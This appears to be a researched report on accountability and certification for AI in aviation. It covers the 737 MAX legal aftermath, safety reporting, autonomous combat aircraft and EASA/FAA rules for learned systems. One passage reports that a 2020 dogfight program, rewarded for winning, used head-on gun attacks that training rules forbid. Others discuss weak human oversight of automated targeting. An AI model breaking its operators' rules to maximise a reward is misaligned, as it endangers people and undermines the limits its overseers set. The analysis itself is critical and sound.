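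The program fails the tracking condition because it kept saving fuel when the crew had a much stronger reason to protect the speed. It fails the tracing condition because no single person both knew about the flaw and accepted responsibility for the speed. The engineers knew about the flaw but considered the pilot responsible for the speed, and the captain accepted that responsibility without knowing about the flaw.

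Meaningful human control is the most useful of the three accounts because a manufacturer can apply it before anyone is hurt. Elish's account is more useful to investigators, who can use it to check whether they are blaming the captain only because she was the last person who could have acted.

If the captain had been reading her phone, she would deserve blame, but the manufacturer would deserve no less, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided. If instead the failure had never appeared in ten million simulated approaches, and the manufacturer had disclosed everything it knew, then perhaps nobody would deserve blame. That would be a real gap in responsibility, but aviation has always had accidents that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and the passengers would still be owed money and an explanation.

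### Who answered for the 737 MAX

MCAS, the function that forced the two aircraft's noses down, contained no machine learning, and many people at Boeing understood it. Matthias's responsibility gap should therefore not have arisen, yet no individual has been convicted over the crashes.

US prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government, and agreed not to pursue the charge if the company paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. In 2024 they decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms of that plea. In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors dropped the demand for a guilty plea, and O'Connor dismissed the case in November.

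Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that the final deal required Boeing to pay a $243.6 million fine, spend $455 million on its compliance, safety and quality programmes, and pay $444.5 million to the victims' families. The families' money averages about $1.28 million for each of the 346 people who died. O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" to keep the public safe, but that he had no power to block it.

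An appeals court agreed in March 2026 that it could not revive the dropped criminal case against Boeing. In May, the court refused to hear the families again (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

WTOP's *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that the government defended the deal on the grounds that a jury might have acquitted Boeing. According to Boeing's lawyer, more than 60 families supported the deal. Others wanted a trial. Yamat, in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*, quotes Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the Ethiopian crash and felt that "there wouldn't be meaningful accountability without a trial." The deal guaranteed money and reforms but could not make witnesses explain in public who decided what, as a trial could have.

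Families have also sued for damages. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer killed in Ethiopia. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes the case as the third of its kind to go before an Illinois federal jury. These trials decide how much Boeing owes, because Boeing had already accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in a 2021 agreement with the families, who gave up any claim to punitive damages.

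Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot, who had dealt with the FAA about training, was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. Boeing had paid to settle its own case in 2021 and accepted that Forkner and a colleague deceived the FAA. Prosecutors stated in that settlement that senior managers did not facilitate the misconduct. The acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove their case against Forkner, so it does not show that he was a moral crumple zone.

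Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, lost his job in December 2019 and left with about $62 million. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg paid $1 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle the US securities regulator's claims that they had misled investors about the aircraft's safety.

Prosecutors charged nobody at the FAA. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that tightened the agency's supervision of manufacturers and required them to disclose more about systems like MCAS. The FAA also revoked the certificate of Xtra Aerospace, the Florida workshop that had repaired Lion Air's faulty sensor.

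The crews could not defend themselves. In April 2019, Muilenburg said that pilots had in some cases not completely followed Boeing's procedures. This was partly true, but Boeing had not told the Lion Air crew that MCAS existed. When Ethiopia published its final report, US and French investigators objected that it included too little about the crew's performance. The objection was reasonable because an investigation should examine every contribution to a crash, including those for which nobody deserves blame.

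Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Hundreds of people at Boeing and the FAA each made or approved a small part of the decision, and it is hard to prove in court that any one of them knew enough to be guilty. Learned controllers could make the problem worse by adding people who choose the training data and the reward, but large organisations can create a responsibility gap without such controllers.

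### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Punishing the people involved can also make the next accident more likely, because it discourages pilots from reporting mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system where pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes and hazards. NASA removes the names, and the FAA does not use the reports to punish those who file them, except for accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it from another source. NASA runs the system instead of the FAA because pilots would be less willing to admit mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences.

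Suppose two other crews had seen the speed drop and recovered before the invented accident. A report of this kind from either crew might have prevented it. The most useful report would be frank, such as "I was looking at the map and did not notice for five seconds." The manufacturer would learn from that sentence that its assumption about pilots was wrong, but a prosecutor could use it as evidence of negligence.

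In 2000, Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a near-collision on a runway at Amsterdam. Bert Ruitenberg, a Dutch controller, reported that his colleagues filed about half as many incident reports the following year. A single case cannot prove that the prosecution caused the drop, and controllers had an interest in saying it did, but one would expect prosecution to discourage reporting.

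Protecting safety information has drawbacks for victims and their families. US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in lawsuits over damages, which keeps investigators out of disputes about money but makes families prove again what the agency has already found. Families who want a public account of who failed may also see a confidential system as a way for the industry to protect itself.

Most aviation authorities try to protect people who make honest mistakes, but not those who act recklessly or deliberately break rules. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to someone monitoring automation, because people normally become inattentive when a system nearly always works. Authorities should judge a captain who missed a falling airspeed by what trained pilots usually do in that position, not by what a perfectly attentive pilot would have done.

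The case for leniency is much weaker for companies than for pilots. A pilot's lapse is usually unintended and over in seconds, whereas a manufacturer that hides a known flaw from the regulator has had months to reconsider. A company should get credit for reporting a flaw promptly, but no protection if it keeps the flaw secret.

### Ethical rules inside the machine

Some researchers want software to weigh ethical considerations itself. Hobbs and Li cite *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming*, by Michael Pflanzer and colleagues, which argues that designers can and should give learning systems an algorithm for ethical decisions. The paper builds on the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which the ethicist Veljko Dubljević developed to describe how people make moral judgements. In this model, people judge the intentions of the person acting (the agent), whether the action follows moral rules (the deed), and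 what results from it (the consequence). These correspond to philosophical traditions that emphasise character, duty and outcomes respectively.

A simplified version might work like this in a cockpit. A passenger is having a heart attack, and an assistant assesses whether to exceed the speed limit near the airport without permission. It scores each part as +1 or −1. The intention is to save a life (+1), the action breaks a rule (−1), and the consequence is that the passenger reaches hospital sooner (+1). The total is +1, so the assistant approves. If the extra speed would bring the aircraft too close to another one, the consequence scores −1 and the total falls to −1, so the assistant refuses.

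The result depends heavily on the weights. If rule-breaking counts three times as much as either of the other parts, the first case scores

1 − 3 + 1 = −1,

and the assistant refuses to speed even when it would endanger nobody. The designers have to choose that weight, so the algorithm applies their moral judgement instead of supplying its own. The agent score is also awkward because the assistant has no intentions. It would have to score the pilot's, which it cannot observe reliably.

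Supporters can reply that designers make ethical choices in any case. A written rule at least lets a regulator see those choices and object to them, and it works when there is no time to ask a person. This is a good argument for writing the choices down.

Hobbs and Li would rather design for ethical use than build an ethical AI. They cite critics who doubt that anyone can code ethical principles into machine learning at all. They also cite one version of the legend of the golem of Prague, in which a clay figure made to defend the city misinterprets its instructions, and Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which robots obey three ranked laws and changing the order or strength of those laws has unintended results.

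Auto GCAS shows how much the wording of such a law can matter. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or let one come to harm through inaction. Auto GCAS's designers split those two duties and ranked "do not interfere" between them. A literal version of Asimov's law would have made the system intervene far more often. The designers got a better result by choosing the order for one narrow task and testing it with pilots.

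Hobbs and Li have the stronger position for aircraft that carry a crew. Limits and priorities in the software are useful, but a general ethics score would be hard to test and could give a manufacturer an excuse to say the machine made the decision. The argument is weaker for a vehicle that has lost contact with everyone who could decide for it, because the designers' written priorities are then the only human judgement available.

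### Combat aircraft that fly with pilots

Those priorities matter most when the aircraft carries weapons. The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to be flown by software trained with machine learning. Between December 2022 and September 2023, its test team made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of software. In September 2023, the aircraft flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at a closing speed of up to 1,200 miles per hour. The Air Force said the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights, but did not disclose who won.

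The team needed written rules as well as skilful controllers. In a simulated contest in 2020, a program trained by machine learning beat an F-16 pilot 5–0. Its designers had rewarded it for winning, and it won partly with head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The X-62A's controllers had to follow those rules.

The X-62A tests had clear lines of responsibility. The safety pilots had studied the aircraft, could disconnect the controller, and would have died in a collision. But the team changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of software per flight, so the pilots depended heavily on engineers to tell them what was different.

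Collaborative combat aircraft will separate these roles. These uncrewed jets fly alongside crewed fighters and take risks that pilots would otherwise take. The Air Force ordered the first two models in June 2026 and expected to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). By September, it wanted at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026).

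FlightGlobal's *US Air Force confirms selection of first autonomous fighter coming by year-end* (2026) explains that one software package flies the aircraft and another carries out the mission, including targeting and the use of air-to-air weapons. A pilot in a crewed fighter assigns tasks to the mission software and receives sensor data from it. Six companies can compete to supply that software, and the Air Force has designed the aircraft to allow switching between suppliers.

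This should keep prices down and speed up improvements, but it makes the tracing condition harder to meet. If an aircraft fires on the wrong target, the cause might lie in the airframe, either software package, the link between them, the pilot's instructions or the commander's orders. A pilot might also have trained with one company's software and then have to use another's in combat.

The pilot may have little time to supervise. Suppose a pilot directs four of these aircraft, each proposes a target once a minute, and checking a proposal properly takes 20 seconds. The checks would take 80 seconds of every minute, which is impossible even if the pilot had no jet of their own to fly. With two aircraft, the checks would take 40 seconds. A pilot who approved all four aircraft's targets anyway would formally be in the loop but would serve as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions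 they had no time to check properly.

#### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It requires testing and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. That flexibility is defensible because a system that shoots down incoming missiles could not wait for approval. But the directive gives a pilot or a court little help in deciding whether a particular commander exercised enough judgment.

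The policy is changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memo also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval does not make them law.

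Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 without public disclosure. The revision describes a future move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine and the statement can both be true, since the doctrine is about the future and the statement is about the present. But the change would leave people monitoring decisions they now make. Pilots already do this kind of monitoring unreliably, with much less at stake in each decision.

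Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memo makes the military chain of command accountable for AI, rather than outside regulators. Commanders have the authority to act quickly and already answer for what their forces do. The drawback is that the organisation that wants the weapon also judges whether it is under control.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered service.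 The Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, if nobody monitors a system in service, the commander responsible for it may not learn that it has become unsafe until it has harmed someone.

Civilians near a target are at the greatest risk from such a failure and have the least say in it. Uncrewed aircraft will probably save some pilots' lives, which is a strong reason to build them, but these civilians cannot consent to the risk, rarely learn what software was involved, and have little chance of suing a foreign military. An investigation that names the person who approved the target and publishes what that person knew may be the only accountability they get.

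## What regulators require of AI in the cockpit

A company that wants to put new software in a civil cockpit has to convince a regulator that the software is safe. It does this for ordinary software largely by tracing everything the software does to a written requirement. That doesn't work for a learned system, because its behaviour comes from training on data. By September 2026, neither Europe nor the US had finished writing rules for such systems. EASA had issued preliminary guidance and proposed its first rules, while the FAA had published a plan.

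### Why the usual method doesn't fit

Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew if they are about to land with the wheels up. Engineers turn this into a requirement that one system sound a horn below 500 feet if the landing gear is up. A programmer writes a line of code that compares the aircraft's height with 500 feet. A reviewer can trace that line to the requirement behind it, and then to the test that checks it. If no requirement accounts for a line, the company has to justify it or remove it.

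Suppose a neural network that has learned to find runways in camera images contains 100,000 numbers, one of which is −0.27. No requirement accounts for that number, and nobody could tell by reading it what would happen if it were −0.28. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, describes the usual links between requirements and design as "broken" in such a system. Engineers also normally list the ways a part can fail, but the FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

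Tracing shows only that engineers built what they specified, and the MCAS specification was dangerous. Regulators therefore also rely on safety assessments, tests and in-service reports, and will have to rely on them more heavily for learned systems.

The FAA separates "learned" systems, which stop changing before they enter service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. Test results for a learned system apply to the version in service, but a learning system may change after it is tested. In 2024, the FAA expected methods for certifying learning systems to remain in early research for more than three years.

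According to the FAA, the latest standard for cockpit collision-avoidance systems, ACAS X, replaces the scenario-based design of TCAS with risk models developed through machine learning.

### What EASA asks for instead

EASA calls its substitute "learning assurance". The agency initially reasoned, as quoted in Aviation Today (2021), that checks should shift to the learning process and to whether the data is correct, complete and representative. It expected the main difficulty to be guaranteeing that a system trained on a sample of data also performs well on new data.

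EASA has companies declare an operational domain, the conditions under which an AI system is meant to work, because no company can photograph every runway in every kind of light. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest draft guidance, says the agency treats this domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can show that a neural network gave its answer in conditions the company had declared and tested, even though they cannot trace that answer to a rule.

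The learned component also needs its own, more detailed domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems* (2026) proposes a way to derive this domain from a description of how people will use the whole system, and uses collision avoidance as an example.

Every AI system goes through the same initial analysis, which covers its users, level, safety, security and ethics. How much more the company must do depends on the level and on how much harm a failure could cause.

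### Taking a landing aid through the steps

EASA's 2024 concept paper includes a visual landing guidance system developed with Daedalean among its trial cases. The landing aid described here is a simpler, invented example. A camera in the nose feeds a neural network that finds the runway, and a display shows the pilots whether they are above or below the correct path. If the approach goes badly wrong, the aid recommends abandoning the landing.

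The company first identifies the users and their tasks. The pilot flying uses the display to judge the descent, and the pilot monitoring compares it with the altimeter. The company declares a domain of paved runways in daylight, with visibility of at least five kilometres. It then assigns the aid level 1B because the aid makes a recommendation; a display alone would be 1A. Connecting the aid to the autopilot would make it 2A, and the company would have to repeat much of the assessment.

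The safety assessment considers what happens if the guidance is wrong. In daylight, the crew can check it against the runway ahead, so the company might rate the failure as "major". In fog, the same error could be catastrophic. The "major" rating therefore depends on the aid staying within its domain, and the aid should warn the crew when conditions fall outside that domain. The rating also depends on pilots noticing bad guidance. Boeing made a similar assumption about MCAS, so this company should measure how often pilots catch the error while any other alarms that would accompany it are sounding.

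#### Showing that the data is good enough

Two kinds of paving, four light conditions, three states of the ground and three approach angles give 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations. Suppose the company has a million photographs, but only 200 show one particular combination, a concrete runway edged with snow, with a low sun ahead. If the network gets 10% of those 200 wrong and everything else right, it makes 20 mistakes in a million and is 99.998% accurate. But a crew flying into northern Finland in February might meet those conditions every day for a week, and the guidance could be wrong about one time in ten. This is why EASA asks for data that is representative as well as plentiful.

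The company then tests the finished network on 30,000 new photographs, and it makes no mistakes. If the photographs were independent, the company could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1 in 10,000. But the photographs come from 1,000 approaches, 30 from each, and glare that spoils one photograph will usually spoil the next. If mistakes tend to affect whole approaches, the company can be 95% confident only that the network makes mistakes on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 approaches.

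Suppose the safety assessment allows bad guidance on one approach in 100,000. To demonstrate that by testing alone, the company would need about 300,000 approaches without a failure. It could instead add a conventional program that compares the camera's answer with the aircraft's satellite position. If the network goes wrong on 3 approaches in 1,000 and the program misses one in 300 of those errors, the combined rate is

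3/1,000 × 1/300 = 1/100,000.

This works only if the two fail independently. Glare does not affect satellite signals, but an error in the stored runway position could make the program reject good guidance or accept bad guidance.

#### Explanation, override and monitoring

According to mefby, EASA distinguishes the explanations users need from those engineers and investigators need. The display could outline the runway the network has found, so that a pilot at 300 feet, who has no use for the network's numbers, can see at once if it has picked a taxiway. This fits the research finding that explanations help when people can check them. The aid can store the images and its answers for investigators.

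At level 1B, the pilot can easily override the aid by ignoring it or turning off the display. At level 2A, the pilot would need to disconnect the aid from the autopilot quickly without losing other functions, which the King Air crew could not do with Autoland.

The company must also check its assumptions after the aid enters service. If it expects the satellite check to reject the camera's answer once in 1,000 approaches, it should see about five rejections in the first 5,000. If it sees 15, something is probably wrong, because that many would occur by chance only about once in 4,000 such periods. For example, new solar panels beside one airport might look like a runway. Running the aid on normal flights without showing its output to the crew could reveal the problem before anyone relied on it, and mefby reports that EASA's draft allows for such "shadow operations".

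Monitoring protects people only if someone acts on the results. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after estimating that it would crash again. The company and EASA should therefore agree before certification on what error rate would lead them to warn crews and what rate would lead them to withdraw the aid.

### What the ethics assessment adds

EASA adapted its ethics assessment from questions that a European Commission expert group wrote for AI in general. The questions cover human oversight, safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, effects on society and accountability.

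The slides in EASA's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* include an objective that level 2 systems carry "no risk of creating attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour, or manipulating the end user's behaviour". A system and its planned use must also not have "socially unacceptable characteristics".

These objectives address real problems, but a company would find them hard to meet as written. Nobody can show that a system carries no risk of attachment, and "socially unacceptable" leaves the company and the regulator to decide whose standards count. Over-reliance is easier to test, because researchers can give pilots wrong advice and count how many follow it. EASA has moved over-reliance to its human-factors requirements, which seems the right place.

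Limiting the attachment objective to level 2 is also questionable, because attachment probably depends more on how a system presents itself than on how much authority it has. A pilot is unlikely to grow fond of a line on a display, even if the system behind it can fly the aircraft. A voice assistant that chats with the crew through the night might inspire more affection, although it only gives advice and is therefore level 1.

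Under the 2024 concept paper, companies should also assess whether users will lose skills and use training to reduce that risk. The landing aid could have helped the Asiana captain, who had to judge his descent into San Francisco largely by eye, but pilots who always used it would get less practice at making that judgement. The company could recommend that crews regularly turn off the display in good weather, but it cannot make airlines pay for the training, so regulators would have to require it.

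Fairness is a less obvious issue for a landing aid. If most of its training photographs come from large airports in rich countries, the aid will probably work less well at a small airport in Nepal. The company could exclude such airports from the aid's operating domain, which would prevent accidents caused by the aid but deny help to crews who may need it more. Collecting better data would be fairer but would cost more.

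### Which texts are binding

None of EASA's AI texts is a general rule yet.

| Text | Date | What it covers | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Machine learning at levels 1 and 2 | Published guidance, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | General standards for levels 1 and 2 | Proposed rules; comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Adds level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August |
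| Second rule proposal | Planned for 2026 | Would apply the general standards to each area of aviation | Still to come |

EASA published the first proposal on 10 November, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Ten months later, AVweb reported that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gives the timing of the second proposal.

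Guidance can still affect a particular product. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) says the agency was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, requirements specific to one design. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA thought it might certify an AI-based traffic detection system in early 2026 and planned to keep assessing the system's safety in service.

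#### How the AI Act reaches the cockpit

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, good data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements affect makers of cockpit systems only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation law so that officials must take the requirements into account when they write detailed rules on aviation AI. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response.

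This indirect approach makes sense because aviation already has a regulator and a certification process, which a second process could contradict. But "take into account" gives EASA more freedom than "comply with" would, and companies will not know exactly how the Act will affect them until the aviation rules are final.

The Act also leaves gaps. EASA's roadmap, written when the Act was still a draft, lists airworthiness, air traffic management and uncrewed aircraft as the areas the Act would affect. The list omits pilot training, which the landing aid's safety depends on. EASA wants its general standards to work in other areas of aviation later, which could close this gap.

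### What the June 2026 draft would allow

At level 3, a person no longer supervises every action. According to mefby, EASA's draft offers two substitutes for that supervision. With remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system sends an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors in place of a person. EASA intends both to satisfy the human oversight requirement in Article 14 of the AI Act.

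A remote overseer takes over late and without a clear picture of the situation, which is the weakness Bainbridge described. Remote oversight also depends on the system detecting when it needs human intervention.

Delegating oversight to a second machine could be safer when a person has no time to act, as Auto GCAS has shown. But it is hard to call this human oversight, because Article 14 requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee a system while it is in use. People would still choose the limits the second machine enforces, and EASA may consider that enough. It would be more honest to admit that nobody is overseeing the flight and ask whether the operation is safe anyway.

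The draft would also give credit for what mefby calls a "net safety benefit". Certification usually considers the harm a system could do if it failed, not the accidents it might prevent. Under the draft, a company that shows its system improves safety overall could reduce the required level of assurance by one step. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would have to approve it.

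Suppose crews crash 10 times in 10 million landings without a hypothetical aid. The aid would prevent seven of those crashes but cause two new ones, reducing the total to five, so requiring that it never cause a crash would lead to more deaths. However, the company has to estimate how many crashes the aid will prevent before it enters service, and it has an interest in a high estimate. If the aid prevented only one crash and still caused two, the total would rise to 11.

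The people killed in the two new crashes would also be different from those the aid saved. Auto GCAS's designers put "do no harm" ahead of preventing collisions, while EASA's credit would allow slightly more risk of harm in return for a larger benefit. That trade can be justified for passengers who both bear the risk and receive the benefit on every flight, but the company should first have to support its estimate with evidence from shadow operations.

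### What aviation professionals object to

EASA surveyed people who work in aviation and either use AI or expect it to affect their work. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports 231 valid responses to the survey, which ran for three weeks and closed in January 2024. Respondents read eight hypothetical cases and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. The average rating across all cases was 4.4.

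| Case | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assigning airlines to airport terminals | 4.88 |
| Working in a team with an AI system | 4.71 |
| Assigning crew members to flights | 4.56 |
| Helping pilots abandon a landing | 4.46 |
| Recognising speech in voice communications | 4.43 |
| Helping with maintenance | 4.36 |
| Monitoring a pilot's body for signs of workload | 4.18 |
| Replacing air traffic controllers' work, with a risk of lost skills | Lowest of the eight; comfort alone was 3.62 |

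The middling average scores do not show that respondents lacked clear opinions, which is how Berlenga interprets them. If half the respondents chose 2 and half chose 7, the average would be 4.5 although everyone had a strong view. The number of respondents who rejected at least one case, 171 of 231, is more informative. EASA (2025) described this as approximately two-thirds, but it is 74%.

The reasons respondents gave match much of the research on monitoring. In the case about lost skills, they expected that controllers who no longer practised their work would be unable to take over if the technology failed. Those who disliked physiological monitoring worried about intrusion and threats to their careers. At least 80% wanted regulation in every case where the survey asked about it.

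The survey's results do not represent airline pilots in general. About three-quarters of respondents worked directly with AI, and 17% worked in regulation. EASA recruited them through its own AI community and online, so people with a particular interest in the subject were more likely to answer.

The survey did not include passengers, but EASA plans to survey the public as well. Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* lists five uses of AI for the public survey: landing drones, managing air traffic before flights, predicting maintenance, taxiing aircraft and planning airport operations. None of them involves AI helping to fly a passenger aircraft, the use in which passengers have the most at stake. EASA has also said that public approval would not replace certification.

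#### Objections from unions and industry

Pilot unions object to replacing a pilot with automation, and EASA's level 2B would cover a virtual co-pilot. EASA has postponed this dispute by pausing its work on single-pilot operations. Its replies to comments on NPA 2025-07 may show whether it will address other objections.

Some companies have changed their technology because of the cost of certification. EASA found that aviation's strict safety standards were pushing some of them towards symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge and is easier to inspect than a neural network. This suggests that the standards influence designs before the standards become law. The shift could make systems safer, but symbolic AI is not a substitute if it cannot do the required task, such as recognising a runway in a photograph.

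One survey respondent proposed regulating AI like people, because neither behaves in a completely predictable way. The comparison partly holds, since examiners license pilots by testing what they do rather than tracing their thoughts, and learning assurance works in a similar way. But pilots differ, so a weakness in one is unlikely to appear in all of them at once, whereas every copy of a network has the same weakness, and new solar panels or an unusual snowfall could expose it across a whole fleet. Approving a network therefore needs much more evidence than licensing a pilot.

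### How the FAA's plan differs

The FAA released its roadmap more than four years after EASA's first one, as The Air Current noted. The FAA's roadmap contains principles and planned research, but no levels of AI and no objectives for applicants to meet. The agency would start with experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would do little harm, and develop its methods from that experience. In 2024, it thought that the US and other countries might agree on methods for the most critical learned systems in three to five years.

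The two agencies agree that designers should begin with less dangerous uses and monitor systems in service. The FAA is more openly sceptical about run time assurance filters. In its research plan, it asks why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't the primary system. In AFRL's docking example, the filter can't be the primary system because it can keep a spacecraft slow but cannot bring it to the station by itself. Where a backup can do the whole job well enough, however, the FAA's question is a strong argument against using a learned controller at all.

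The FAA leaves ethics out of its plan because it has no authority over wider social questions. It would still treat some unfairness as a safety problem, such as a health monitor that works better for pilots of some ethnicities than for others, which is the FAA's own example. The landing aid's poor performance in Nepal would probably count too. The FAA would give privacy and emotional attachment less attention than European regulators do. It could still consider loss of skill, because it wants to handle the effects of automation on people under its existing human-factors rules.

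The agencies also describe AI differently. The FAA wants designers to treat it as an algorithm or a computer, and states that it "cannot be a copilot" or part of crew resource management. EASA uses the phrase "human-AI teaming" and describes a virtual co-pilot. The practical difference is smaller than the wording suggests, since EASA also recognises that software has no awareness. Both agencies want pilots to understand what the system does and how it fails.

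EASA and the FAA differ more on responsibility. EASA holds the pilot accountable throughout level 2. The FAA reasons that when automation takes over a task, responsibility shifts from the operator to the system's designer, unless the law assigns it elsewhere. Section 91.3 still makes the pilot in command responsible for the flight, so the designer's responsibility would add to the pilot's, not replace it.

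Aviation professionals seem closer to the FAA on this point. In the survey question about who should be accountable for a system that works in a team with a person, 39% of the answers named the organisation that deploys it and only 6% named the person using it. Berlenga wanted EASA to consider the question further in Issue 3. If the landing aid gave wrong guidance in conditions the company had declared safe, and a trained crew had no realistic chance of noticing, EASA would have good reason to look at the company's evidence and the airline's training before looking at the crew.
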